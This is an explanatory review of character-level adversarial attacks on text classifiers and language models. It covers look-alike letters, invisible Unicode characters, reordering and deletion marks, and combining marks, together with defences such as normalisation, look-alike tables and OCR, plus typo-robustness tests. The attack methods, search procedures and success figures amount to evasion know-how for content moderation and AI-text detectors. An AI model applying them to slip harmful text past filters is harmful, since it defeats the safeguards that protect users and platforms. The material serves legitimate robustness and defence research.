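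Their defence was a character-level classifier with a small image network in front, trained first on clean text and then on perturbed text. They tested it on news stories, encyclopaedia entries and Yelp reviews. The image network made the classifier more robust without lowering its accuracy on clean text. Training on perturbed text helped most on the encyclopaedia entries, where they report a further gain of 35%. On Yelp reviews, accuracy still dropped by up to 15% under attack, partly because some of the description neighbours are hard for people to recognise too.

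The more elaborate image network was no better as a defence than the raw pixels used in 2019. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network memorises its examples because twenty neighbours per letter are too few for it to learn what makes shapes similar.

### Random replacement is not the worst case

VIPER produces one random version of each text without searching for the most harmful one, so its results measure average damage. Even with the accent list, where each letter has a single alternative, a comment of 100 letters has 2<sup>100</sup> versions, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. With twenty neighbours per letter, a single six-letter word has 21<sup>6</sup> = 85,766,121 versions. A score under one random draw is therefore an even looser upper bound on robust accuracy than a score under a search such as TextBugger's.

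Eger and colleagues considered altering only the important words but decided against it, because those words differ from task to task and VIPER was meant to work without any knowledge of the target. But someone writing an insult knows which word is insulting. Altering only that word would probably fool the classifier more often than VIPER does, and the rest of the comment would stay fully readable.

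Repeating the random draw is enough to turn VIPER into a search. The version in OpenAttack, a toolkit of attack programs, alters a sentence up to 120 times by default and stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes. Suppose a single random version fools a classifier 1% of the time. If the tries are independent, at least one of 120 succeeds with probability

$$1-0.99^{120}\approx 0.70$$

At 5% per try, the probability is 99.8%. Success rates from this program are therefore not comparable with the losses that Eger and colleagues measured in 2019, although both attacks are called VIPER. Unlike the original, which needs nothing from the classifier, the toolkit's version needs the classifier's answer after every try.

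### Tests on BERT-style classifiers

The 2019 tests used models from just before BERT and its relatives became standard. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) tested one of those relatives, RoBERTa, on a benchmark of ten kinds of damage to text. Besides look-alikes, the benchmark includes keyboard slips, shuffled letters, missing vowels, missing last letters, words run together, phonetic spellings, errors people made on Wikipedia and "intruders" (punctuation marks or spaces inside a word). Keller and colleagues took most of their damaged sentences from the same benchmark.

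Eger and Benz found look-alikes with a network that compresses each character's image into 256 numbers and learns to redraw the character from them. Unlike VIPER, their program applies the probability p twice, first to pick words and then to replace each letter in those words, so at p = 0.5 it replaces about a quarter of all letters.

The table gives AUCROC for toxic comments, and accuracy on an entailment task with three possible answers. The columns headed "trained on others" are for models trained on the nine other kinds of damage but not on look-alikes.

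| p | Letters replaced, approx. | Toxic comments, no defence | Toxic comments, trained on others | Entailment, no defence | Entailment, trained on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.86 | 0.93 | 53.1% | 70.8% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.64 | 0.85 | 35.3% | 48.8% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.48 | 0.75 | 34.4% | 40.2% |

Without a defence, RoBERTa performed at chance level on both tasks at p = 0.8. At p = 0.5, its entailment accuracy was already close to the one-third expected by chance. Keyboard slips at p = 0.5 left its toxicity score at 0.88 and its entailment accuracy at 60.2%, so look-alikes reduced performance much more than ordinary typing errors.

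RoBERTa, a larger and newer model than the 2019 toxicity classifier, was also vulnerable to VIPER, and may have been more so. It lost 31% of its clean score with about a quarter of letters replaced, while the 2019 classifier lost 30% with nine in ten replaced. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different lists of neighbours. RoBERTa's clean score of 0.93 also looks low, because every version trained on damaged text scored 0.96 or more on clean comments.

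Eger and Benz attribute part of the damage to RoBERTa's tokeniser, which splits words at unusual characters. The text then takes up more tokens, and RoBERTa can process only a limited number at once, so the end of a long comment may be cut off.

Training on other kinds of damage recovered a good part of the performance lost on toxic comments. Training on look-alikes did better, with scores of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.85 at the three levels, but Eger and Benz call this an unrealistic upper bound because a developer seldom knows the attack in advance. Training on intruders alone gave 0.94, 0.86 and 0.75, almost the same as training on all nine other kinds together. This fits the 2019 finding that even random replacements help, since a model can learn to cope with damaged words regardless of the kind of damage.

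Across all ten kinds of damage, RoBERTa's loss grew roughly in line with the number of changed characters. Eger and Benz conclude that a successful attacker mainly has to change many characters, but this is true only of attackers who choose the places at random. Charmer, which searches for the most harmful place to edit, usually needed only one or two edits.

In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) tested Detoxify, a toxicity classifier based on BERT, on 2,000 altered comments. Accented letters had almost no effect, because BERT's tokeniser removed the accents before the text reached the model, turning "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you". This protection comes from the tokeniser, so a classifier whose tokeniser keeps accents would not have it. Description neighbours still lowered Detoxify's performance, because removing accents does not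 turn a Cyrillic letter into a Latin one.

### Measuring whether people can read the result

Seth and colleagues asked people to judge legibility instead of using a rule of thumb, such as a limit on the number of edits. They took 7,600 common English words of four to fourteen letters and replaced some letters with look-alikes from more than 100 scripts. An annotator saw two altered versions of the same word, without the original, and said whether the left one was easier to read, the right one was, both were equally legible, or neither was legible.

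Seth and colleagues ran three rounds, making each harder than the last by choosing pairs that were more alike. This concentrated the data near the boundary between legible and illegible, where a rule of thumb is least reliable. For the test set, they collected three answers per pair. All three annotators agreed on 49.1% of the pairs, and two agreed on 43.6%. The researchers discarded the rest, on which all three annotators gave different answers.

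The share of replaced letters was a poor guide to legibility. A simple statistical model given only this share and each replacement's rank in the list of neighbours correctly classified 68.0% of the altered words as legible or illegible, compared with 51.2% for always choosing the more common answer. The best model, which Seth and colleagues adapted from a program that reads text in images, scored 86.8%. VIPER's single setting, p, controls only how many characters change, so two texts with the same p can differ widely in readability.

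ByT5, a language model that reads text as bytes rather than images, did nearly as well, with an accuracy of 84.2% to 84.4% depending on its size. Seth and colleagues suggest that the web pages it was trained on contained look-alike spellings. ByT5 was much worse than the image-based model at identifying which of two altered words was easier to read (77% correct compared with 86%).

They then used the image-based model to filter an attack program's replacements, keeping only the legible ones. These replacements damaged Detoxify's performance more than VIPER's description neighbours did, even when the program altered a smaller share of the letters. GPT-3, a large language model also tested for the 2023 paper, was also worse at deciphering them. VIPER's lists evidently leave out many characters that people can read but models can't.

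Seth and colleagues also found that text becomes very hard to read when VIPER replaces most letters with description neighbours. This seems to conflict with the 2019 result that people recovered at least 93% of characters at p = 0.8. The difference may partly arise because the example printed by Seth and colleagues has every letter replaced, which is harsher than p = 0.8, and because the six participants in 2019 had unlimited time for each sentence. Either way, results at the highest values of p are weaker evidence of a classifier's faults than results at p = 0.1 or 0.2, where people can clearly read the text.

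A developer could use a legibility model to define the attack surface, so that B(x) contains every version that people can read instead of every version within a fixed number of edits. The 2023 model is not yet good enough for that. It covers only one-for-one replacements in single words, so it can't judge a word with added, missing or swapped letters. It probably underrates legibility in running text, where context helps the reader. It may also overrate some words, because the annotators said they could read a word without typing what they had read. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words because someone shown "ban" would call it perfectly legible even if the original word was "man".

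## Invisible and identical-looking characters

Readers can usually see that VIPER's replacements look odd. Other character changes don't alter how the text looks on screen, so readers have no reason to suspect them.

### What the computer stores and what the reader sees

To display text, software looks up the shape for each character's Unicode number in a font and draws it. Different sequences of numbers can produce the same picture. The Latin "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic "а" is number 1072, but most fonts draw them identically. Some characters have no shape or width, and others only give layout instructions, such as displaying the next part from right to left. These characters have ordinary uses. Persian writers need an invisible character to stop certain letters from joining, and direction marks keep an English name in the correct position within an Arabic sentence.

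A classifier receives text as numeric character codes rather than as the image a reader sees. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) examines how an attacker can exploit this difference. In one example, "123" followed by 97 invisible characters looks like three characters but counts as 100. The paper also reports that a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same phrase with 250 invisible characters in it returned none.

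### Four kinds of hidden change

| Kind | What the attacker does | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Adds characters with no shape or width | "father" reaches a translation program as "fat" and "her" |
| Homoglyphs | Replaces a letter with one that looks the same | With a Cyrillic "а" in "paypal", Google Translate gave the Russian word for "father" |
| Reordering marks | Stores text in one order and has the screen show it in another | The reader sees account 1234, but the French translation has 4321 |
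| Deletion marks | Adds a letter and a code that erases it from view | "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% toxic to 8.2% |

An invisible character inside a word can make the tokeniser split the word in two, and the character may also be processed as an unknown token. A homoglyph turns a common word into one that is rare or missing from the model's vocabulary. Reordering attacks give the model letters in the wrong order, and deletion attacks give it letters that the reader can't see, because the model receives the stored text rather than the displayed text.

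Deletion characters are the hardest to use in practice. Most programs don't copy erased text, so the attacker has to send the stored characters directly to the model.

Boucher and colleagues allowed the attacker at most five insertions, counting each invisible character, homoglyph, swapped pair of characters or erased letter as one. This count differs from edit distance because a single swap takes ten hidden characters. Three swaps can therefore add about thirty characters to the stored text without changing how it looks on screen.

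The attack is black-box. To decide where the changes go, it uses differential evolution, a search method that improves a set of candidates by mixing them:

1. The program makes 32 random choices of where to put the changes and which characters to use.
2. For each choice, it builds a rival by combining settings from three of the others.
3. It runs the model on the rival and keeps whichever of the two does more damage.
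4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to ten times and returns the best result.

The search ran the model about 350 times per text. It took 18 seconds for a toxic comment and 51 seconds for a pair of sentences in an entailment task. Boucher and colleagues expect a longer search to lower accuracy further, so their results are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

### One insertion, three insertions and five

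The main example is the sentence "And I think about my father", which a Facebook program translated into French. The BLEU metric measures how closely the translation matches a correct one.

| Invisible characters | The French output, put back into English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | And I think about my father. | 100 |
| 1 | And I think that it's the end of the line for my father. | 19.3 |
| 2 | And I think that worry about my body fat worries him. | 12.4 |
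| 3 | One person's soul must not be confused with another person's soul. | 1.9 |

The first character split "about" into "a" and "bout", which is French for "end". The second result comes from splitting "father". This is only one sentence, but Boucher and colleagues conclude from all their tests that one insertion significantly lowers the performance of a vulnerable model and three make most models useless.

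The tests covered five open models and three commercial services. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change, and most to all four. The table gives results for four of the open models with up to five insertions.

| Model and task | Worst result | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, entailment | Gave the label the attacker wanted up to 80.0% of the time | Worked |
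| BERT, finding names | Gave the label the attacker wanted up to 90.2% of the time | No effect |
| DistilBERT, recognising emotions | Gave the label the attacker wanted up to 79.2% of the time | No effect |
| IBM's classifier, toxic comments | Performance fell by up to 75% | No effect |

The entailment attacker aimed for each of the three labels in turn, so about 33% of attempts would have succeeded without any change to the text. Hiding the model's probabilities hardly helped, because the attack still succeeded 79.6% of the time when the model returned only its label. The test on names counted an attack as a success if a single token received the wanted label, which favours the attacker.

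Boucher and colleagues think invisible characters failed on three models either because the tokenisers ignored them or because the models' training data contained them. The first explanation is more likely. BERT and DistilBERT share a tokeniser that cleans its input, while RoBERTa has a different one.

The tests on commercial services were small, with 50 comments for Google's Perspective and 20 sentences each for Google's and Microsoft's translation services. Texts prepared to attack one translator also damaged the output of the other.

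On the entailment model, ten hidden changes were about as successful as the visible edits of TextBugger and DeepWordBug. But an attacker can keep adding hidden changes without making the text unreadable, as too many visible edits would.

### The same trick without a search

In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) tested invisible characters on twelve commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Their attack follows a fixed rule and never queries the target. A program finds the negative words in a hateful tweet and puts an invisible character in the middle of each one, or between all of its letters. They applied the attack to 1,094 tweets.

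The table shows the median score for each version, which measures toxicity for the first two services and negative sentiment for the other four.

| Service | Original | One per negative word | Between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
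| IBM Watson | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Pajola and Conti count eleven of the twelve services as vulnerable, meaning that their scores shifted at all, and eight as strongly affected. A comment that Perspective scores at 0.84 would still exceed many moderation thresholds, so the two toxicity services performed fairly well.

The classifiers they trained themselves show that the results differ so much because models handle invisible characters differently. With one invisible character in each negative word, their word-level networks labelled 37–38% of negative tweets positive, up from 6–7%. For a character-level network that turned invisible characters into "unknown" symbols, the share rose only from 7.6% to 12.5%. The attack had no effect on another character-level network, which discarded all unrecognised characters.

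The two studies agree that whether an invisible character does harm depends mostly on how the software handles it before the model runs. They differ in how much control the attacker has. Pajola and Conti got Google Translate to turn "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you", but only by luck, because they could not choose the output. Boucher's group could often force a particular label because their program monitored the model's outputs.

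### Cleaning the text first

The simplest defence is to delete invisible characters before classifying the text. When Pajola and Conti did this, a sentiment program gave the altered tweets the same scores as the originals.

For the other control characters, a program has to carry out the instructions as a screen would and pass on the result, rather than just delete the characters. If it strips the reordering marks from the bank example, the model still receives 4321, because that is the stored order. If it strips a deletion mark, the extra letter that the mark would have erased stays in the text. Homoglyphs are unaffected by either deleting control characters or carrying out their instructions.

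Unicode also defines normalisation forms, which are standard ways of rewriting characters that have more than one code. NFC joins a letter and a separate accent into one character where it can. NFKC also replaces variants such as wide or joined letters with plain ones. (NFD and NFKD make the same replacements but leave accents separate.)

| Stored text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e + separate accent | é | é |
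| Wide letter ａ | ａ | a |
| Joined letters ﬁ | ﬁ | fi |
| Cyrillic а (number 1072) | Cyrillic а (number 1072) | Cyrillic а (number 1072) |

None of the four normalization forms changes the Cyrillic letter in the last row, because Unicode treats it as a different letter, not as another way of writing the Latin one. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tests this directly on a detector of AI-written text. Homoglyphs fooled the detector 41% of the time, and still 41% after NFKC. Using a table to map look-alikes to Latin letters cut this to 2%. The detector was poor, labelling 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written at its default setting, but the comparison between the two kinds of cleaning still holds.

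A table can only repair the characters it lists, but a longer table does not always work better. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared their own list of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list of look-alikes. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the short one 61.8%, but only the short list restored the performance of the AI-text detectors they tested. The full list also made four of the nine detectors flag more unaltered human text. This is probably because Unicode designed the list for checking whether two names look alike, not for cleaning prose. It changes ordinary English characters too, turning "m" into "rn" and the digit "1" into "l". This does no harm if a program converts both names before comparing them, but it fills a normal sentence with misspellings.

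### What cleaning does to other languages

Pajola and Conti justify deleting invisible characters by noting that normal English doesn't need them. But Persian needs some of them, and so do many emoji, which consist of several characters held together by an invisible joiner. Boucher's group suggest that a developer who can't delete these characters should add them to the model's vocabulary. The model would then have a vector for each, but an attacker could still use them to split words.

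Look-alike tables can do more damage. The Russian word "сор" (litter) consists of three letters that look like the Latin letters in "cop", so a table that maps them to Latin turns every Russian "сор" into "cop". The developer could apply the table only to words that mix two alphabets, which would catch the altered "paypal". But an attacker can write all of "cop" in Cyrillic letters, and then only the language of the surrounding text shows which word the writer meant.

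Boucher and colleagues call homoglyphs perhaps the hardest of the four kinds of attack to defend against. Eger's group defended against VIPER by mapping each character to the nearest letter, but this corrupted foreign names.

### Reading the picture instead of the codes

Boucher's group also proposed a defence that covers all four kinds and requires no retraining. A program draws the text as an image, then optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the image back into text for the model.

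Running OCR on an image of the text works like a robust encoding, because all versions of a text that look exactly the same produce the same image and so give the model the same input. In a test on 500 translated sentences for each kind of change, OCR blocked every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used homoglyphs. Some homoglyphs differ slightly in shape from the letters they imitate, and the OCR program misread them more often than normal letters.

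OCR lowered the BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because it makes mistakes there too. A better OCR program would reduce this loss. The result for homoglyphs may be too favourable, because the attacker prepared the texts against the undefended translator and did not look for homoglyphs that OCR misreads.

Other researchers have given models images of text without converting them back to text. In 2019, Eger's group gave a model an image of each character. In *Language Modelling with Pixels*, Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022) trained a model called PIXEL on images of whole passages. PIXEL has no vocabulary. A program draws the text on a strip 16 pixels high and cuts the strip into squares. During training, the program hides a quarter of the squares, in runs of up to six, and the model learns to redraw them. A developer then replaces the redrawing part of the model with a classifier.

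PIXEL was trained on almost the same English text as BERT. Rust and colleagues found it more robust than BERT to look-alike letters, but slightly weaker on languages written in the Latin alphabet. The table gives accuracy at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, after further training in each language.

| Language | BERT | PIXEL | BERT tokens that were "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 96.7% | 0% |
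| Arabic | 95.4% | 95.7% | 1.8% |
| Hindi | 86.4% | 96.3% | 32.6% |
| Korean | 60.0% | 94.2% | 84.7% |

Cleaning protects English at the expense of other languages. PIXEL, which is image-based, improves most over BERT on scripts that BERT's vocabulary covers badly. This is a strong argument for using image-based models in a multilingual service, although BERT is a weak baseline here because its vocabulary was built for English.

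*MIXAR* (2026) describes a newer model of this kind that covers several languages and scripts and can also generate text. The researchers randomly replaced letters in English prompts with look-alikes from Unicode's list. As the share of replaced letters rose, the model's accuracy fell more slowly than that of models with tokenisers. Random replacement is a mild test, for the same reason as with VIPER. The researchers point out that image models are known to be sensitive to deliberately chosen changes.

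### Small marks that mislead image readers

In *When Vision Fails* (2023), Boucher, Blessing and colleagues looked for such changes. An attacker who can only send text can't alter individual pixels, but can insert Unicode combining marks, which add an accent, dot or line to the preceding character, even where no language would use one. Each mark changes a few pixels in the image. The researchers used the same kind of search as in 2021 to choose up to five marks per text and their positions.

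| System | Measure | Clean | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR, then English–French translation | chrF (translation quality) | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| OCR, then IBM's toxicity classifier | Correct labels | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| Image-based German–English translation | chrF (translation quality) | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE, answering questions | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

Two marks were enough to push the toxicity classifier below 50%. The OCR program, Microsoft's TrOCR, was stronger than the one in the 2021 test. Google's CANINE reads character numbers, not images, so its result shows only that working without a vocabulary doesn't protect a model either.

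These changes are visible, so the researchers had to check that people could still read the text. They paid 200 people on a crowdsourcing site and discarded six careless responses. The other 194 people retyped a few marked sentences without the marks, and between 93.3% and 97.9% got each one right. Most mistakes were similar words, such as "tube" for "tub".

The participants also judged whether twelve marked sentences were toxic. The classifier had mislabelled six of these, including "Your house is ugly, too", but between 93.8% and 99.0% of them labelled each of the six correctly. The lowest score on any sentence was 80.4%, for "this band sucks anyways", probably because people disagree about whether that is toxic.

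This is good evidence that people can read text despite a few stray marks, but the sample of texts is small. The researchers picked short sentences by hand, and no group read them without marks, so the study can't measure how much the marks slowed people down or added to their mistakes.

The 2023 paper calls the earlier rendering defences inadequate, and its results rule out relying on the image alone. But its own simple remedy, deleting combining marks before drawing the text, stops this attack completely.

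Deleting combining marks also harms some languages more than others. In German, "schön" means "beautiful" and "schon" means "already". Deletion leaves "ö" intact if it is stored as one character but reduces it to "o" if it is stored as an "o" and a separate mark, so "schön" can reach the model either unchanged or as "schon". Vietnamese uses marks for tone, and some Hindi vowels are themselves combining marks. A developer could protect most accented letters in European languages and Vietnamese by applying NFC first, but this would also protect any of those letters that an attacker used.

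Boucher and colleagues recommend training the image reader on attacked examples for text where the marks matter. They warn that it may then learn to recognise characters that people can no longer make out.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tokenisers have not solved the problem. Of the fourteen that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, some keep invisible characters as three bytes, some give them tokens of their own, and some replace or remove them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) found that all but one of the tokenisers it tested kept every invisible character. The exception, the tokeniser of a small Google model called T5, ignored six of them. Keeping the characters is useful for models that have to handle emoji or Persian, but it means that developers can't rely on the tokeniser to clean the text.

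*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) checked whether altered text messages arrived intact. Invisible characters and homoglyphs did, but the messaging app corrupted the reordering mark before sending it, so the paper left reordering out of its tests of spam filters.

#### Detectors of AI-written text

Much recent work concerns programs that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020), replacing every "e" and "a" with a Cyrillic look-alike left a RoBERTa detector catching only 0.26% of machine-written texts. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) considers using look-alike characters to hide a human writer's style from programs that identify authors.

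Most such tests altered only the machine-written texts. Shill and Nandi also altered the human-written ones and ran nine detectors on both. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human-written texts.

Invisible characters had opposite effects on different detectors. A RoBERTa classifier no longer caught any machine-written text, while detectors that measure how predictable a text is to a language model flagged human-written text as machine-written. A detector based on log-likelihood flagged 98% of the altered human texts, and Binoculars flagged 62%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 2% when it used an older language model, but 99.9% with the stronger models that its developers recommend.

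Altering only the machine-written texts hides how much the attack harms the detector. The log-likelihood detector has an AUROC of 0.752 on clean text. When Shill and Nandi altered only the machine-written texts, its AUROC rose to 0.996, because it was mostly separating texts with invisible characters from texts without them. When they altered the human-written texts too, it fell to 0.576, not far above guessing.

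These texts contained so many invisible characters that they had no three-character sequences in common with the originals. A few stray invisible characters from a copied web page would presumably have less effect, so the 98% figure is not an estimate of how often detectors wrongly flag ordinary writers.

Cleaning restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters to their exact original form, and all nine detectors returned to their normal performance. The log-likelihood detector again flagged 1% of human texts. After homoglyph attacks, the short look-alike table brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. Cleaning cannot undo synonym replacement, because the altered text contains only ordinary characters.

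The detector in *Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) also uses cleaning as evidence. It receives the text and several measures of how much cleaning changed it, such as the edit distance between the two versions. At a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, it caught 82.6% of machine-written texts after the attacks that change whole sentences, compared with 48.8% for a detector trained on altered examples. Shill and Nandi's results suggest a risk in this approach. If most of the altered text in the training data is machine-written, the detector may learn that any large correction indicates machine writing, and then flag human text that picked up hidden characters by accident.

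The detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) removes invisible characters and maps look-alikes to standard characters before judging a text. The researchers originally cleaned the training texts too, but this removed altered examples that the model could have learned from, so they now train it on the raw texts.

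## Misspelt input to large language models

Large language models learn mostly from web text, so common misspellings such as "teh" appear many times in their training data. The models handle random typos fairly well, but recent tests still show drops in performance, which vary widely by model, task and language.

A developer can use a large language model as a classifier by listing the labels in a prompt, without training it for the task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests how well 41 open models used this way identify what the user wants in 500 requests to a digital assistant. Random typos lowered the accuracy of the most robust competitive model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 1.3 percentage points and the accuracy of the others by 6.9 to 26 points. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an earlier model of the same size, was the most accurate on clean text (71.8%)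 but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The paper used only one random set of typos, and a gap of 1.3 points amounts to only six or seven requests, so another set could change the ranking. But the two Qwen models differ by about ten points, which is probably too much to be chance. A developer can't tell from a model's accuracy on clean text how well it will handle typos.

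### Typos based on keyboard layouts

The most detailed study of the subject covers twelve languages. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, describe MulTypo, a program that imitates slips on a physical keyboard. The user sets a typo rate, such as one typo for every ten words, and the program adds typos one at a time:

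1. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter word.
2. It picks a position in the word. It never picks the first letter, and the chance rises steadily from the second letter to the last, which is twice as likely as the second.
3. It replaces the letter with the one on the next key to the left or right, deletes it, swaps it with its neighbour, or adds a letter from a neighbouring key. Added letters are about half as common as each of the other errors.
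4. It halves the word's chance of being picked again, so that the typos spread through the text.

The program swaps two letters only if a trained typist would use different hands for them. It can turn "beautiful" into "beuatiful", because the left hand types "a" and the right hand types "u", but not into "baeutiful", because the left hand types both "e" and "a". It also doesn't alter numbers, including those written as words, such as "three", since changing them could change the correct answer.

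To check that the typos look human, Zhao and colleagues asked at least fifteen people per language to judge thirty sentences. Half had MulTypo's errors, and half had the same kinds of edit made without regard to keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's fifteen sentences natural, and 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

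### Are reasoning tasks more fragile?

Zhao and colleagues tested eighteen open models from the Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba) and OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) families. They chose three sizes from each family, between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and tested both the base version and the instruction-tuned version, which is further trained to follow instructions. The tasks were entailment, reading comprehension, exam questions, school mathematics and translation, with input typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%.

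At a typo rate of 10%, the instruction-tuned Qwen models' average accuracy across languages hardly changed on entailment but fell from over 50% to about 45% on reading comprehension. Their average accuracy on mathematics fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos harm reasoning more than classification.

Their results for one model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, suggest a different interpretation. The table gives the model's average accuracy in English, German, French and Hindi. The last column shows how much of its lead over random guessing it lost between the lowest and highest typo rates.

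| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Guessing | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 55.8% | 49.3% | 43.2% | 33.3% | 56% |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6% | 64.9% | 61.9% | 25% | 29% |
| Exam questions | 43.4% | 37.5% | 31.3% | 25% | 66% |
| Mathematics | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% | 0% | 28% |

Accuracy on entailment can hardly fall below a third, because there are only three labels, while accuracy in mathematics can fall to zero. As a share of its accuracy above guessing, this model lost twice as much on entailment as in mathematics. The result comes from only one small model, but a small drop in percentage points is weak evidence that classification is safe from typos.

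The same test compared three sources of typos. At a typo rate of 70%, the model solved 38.8% of the mathematics problems with MulTypo's errors, 16.4% with misspellings collected from Wikipedia edits, and 12.0% with edits made without regard to keyboard layout. MulTypo's effect was the mildest in twelve of fifteen comparisons, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as generally lying between the other two. The Wikipedia collection is harsher partly because it replaces some whole words with words of different meaning. If the other two methods altered numbers as well as words, that could explain much of the gap in mathematics. Even so, the losses measured with MulTypo may understate the harm from people's actual mistakes.

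### Size, tuning and examples in the prompt

The next table shows how the instruction-tuned models performed at a typo rate of 10%, averaged over tasks and languages. The losses in points are calculated from the relative losses that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Family | Size | Score with typos | Relative loss | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Small | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma | Medium | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
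| Gemma | Large | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo | Small | 16.3 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo | Medium | 29.2 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo | Large | 36.8 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen | Small | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen | Medium | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen | Large | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

Larger Gemma and OLMo models appear more robust when losses are measured relative to scores on clean text, but Qwen models show no such trend. The largest Gemma model lost almost exactly as many points as the smallest, and its relative loss is lower mainly because its score on clean text is more than twice as high. Larger models are still the better choice for misspelt text because they score higher on it, but they lose about as many correct answers to typos as smaller models do.

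Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the losses caused by typos. The instruction-tuned Gemma models' mathematics scores fell from about 48% to 33% at a typo rate of 40%. In many cases, instruction-tuned models lost at least as many points as the base models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning relies too much on clean prompts.

Worked examples in the prompt did not make the models more robust to typos either. The researchers gave the models zero, one, three or five examples, which contained typos but had correct answers. Gemma and Qwen scored higher with up to three examples, but the gap between clean and misspelt questions stayed nearly the same. OLMo's scores did not improve and sometimes fell, perhaps because it was trained mostly on English.

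Zhao and colleagues also tested models on harder mathematics, with sixty problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American school competition. The Qwen models' accuracy generally fell as the typo rate rose, and the largest model held up best. Each problem accounts for 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between languages or models mean little.

### Typos in other languages

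The table gives the relative loss at a typo rate of 10%. A negative figure means that the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

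Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin alphabet. The results for Gemma and OLMo fit this reasonably well, but typos lowered Qwen's score more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. OLMo's score dropped only slightly in Bengali, probably because it was just 20.3 without typos. The languages were also tested on slightly different sets of tasks.

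The typos were always in the text to be translated, and translation from English held up better than translation into English. The models therefore coped better with typos in English than with typos in the other languages, especially those with little training data, such as Armenian and Georgian.

MulTypo does not cover Chinese, because people usually type Chinese words by their sound and choose the characters from a list. A slip can therefore produce a correctly written but wrong character. Korean has a similar problem with the letters inside its syllable blocks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* reports that errors in these letters lowered models' exam scores more than missing spaces did, including for two large models, Qwen3-235B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026).

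### Larger commercial models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open models on six collections of multiple-choice questions. Each word had a 50% chance of a typo, which could affect several of its letters. The table gives average accuracy for some of the models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Clean | With typos | Loss in points |
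|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 74.36% | 4.28 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 64.65% | 9.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 73.99% | 7.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 58.92% | 7.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 34.16% | 9.32 |

Typos, missing words, and split or merged words almost never made the questions unanswerable. GPT-5 judged that only five of 2,400 altered questions had lost essential information, and its judgements agreed closely with those of three experts.

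Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score less than the other models' scores. Runs of extra spaces harmed it more, lowering its score by 6.49 points. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with almost no internal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. Its loss from typos also varied greatly between the six collections, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 17 points.

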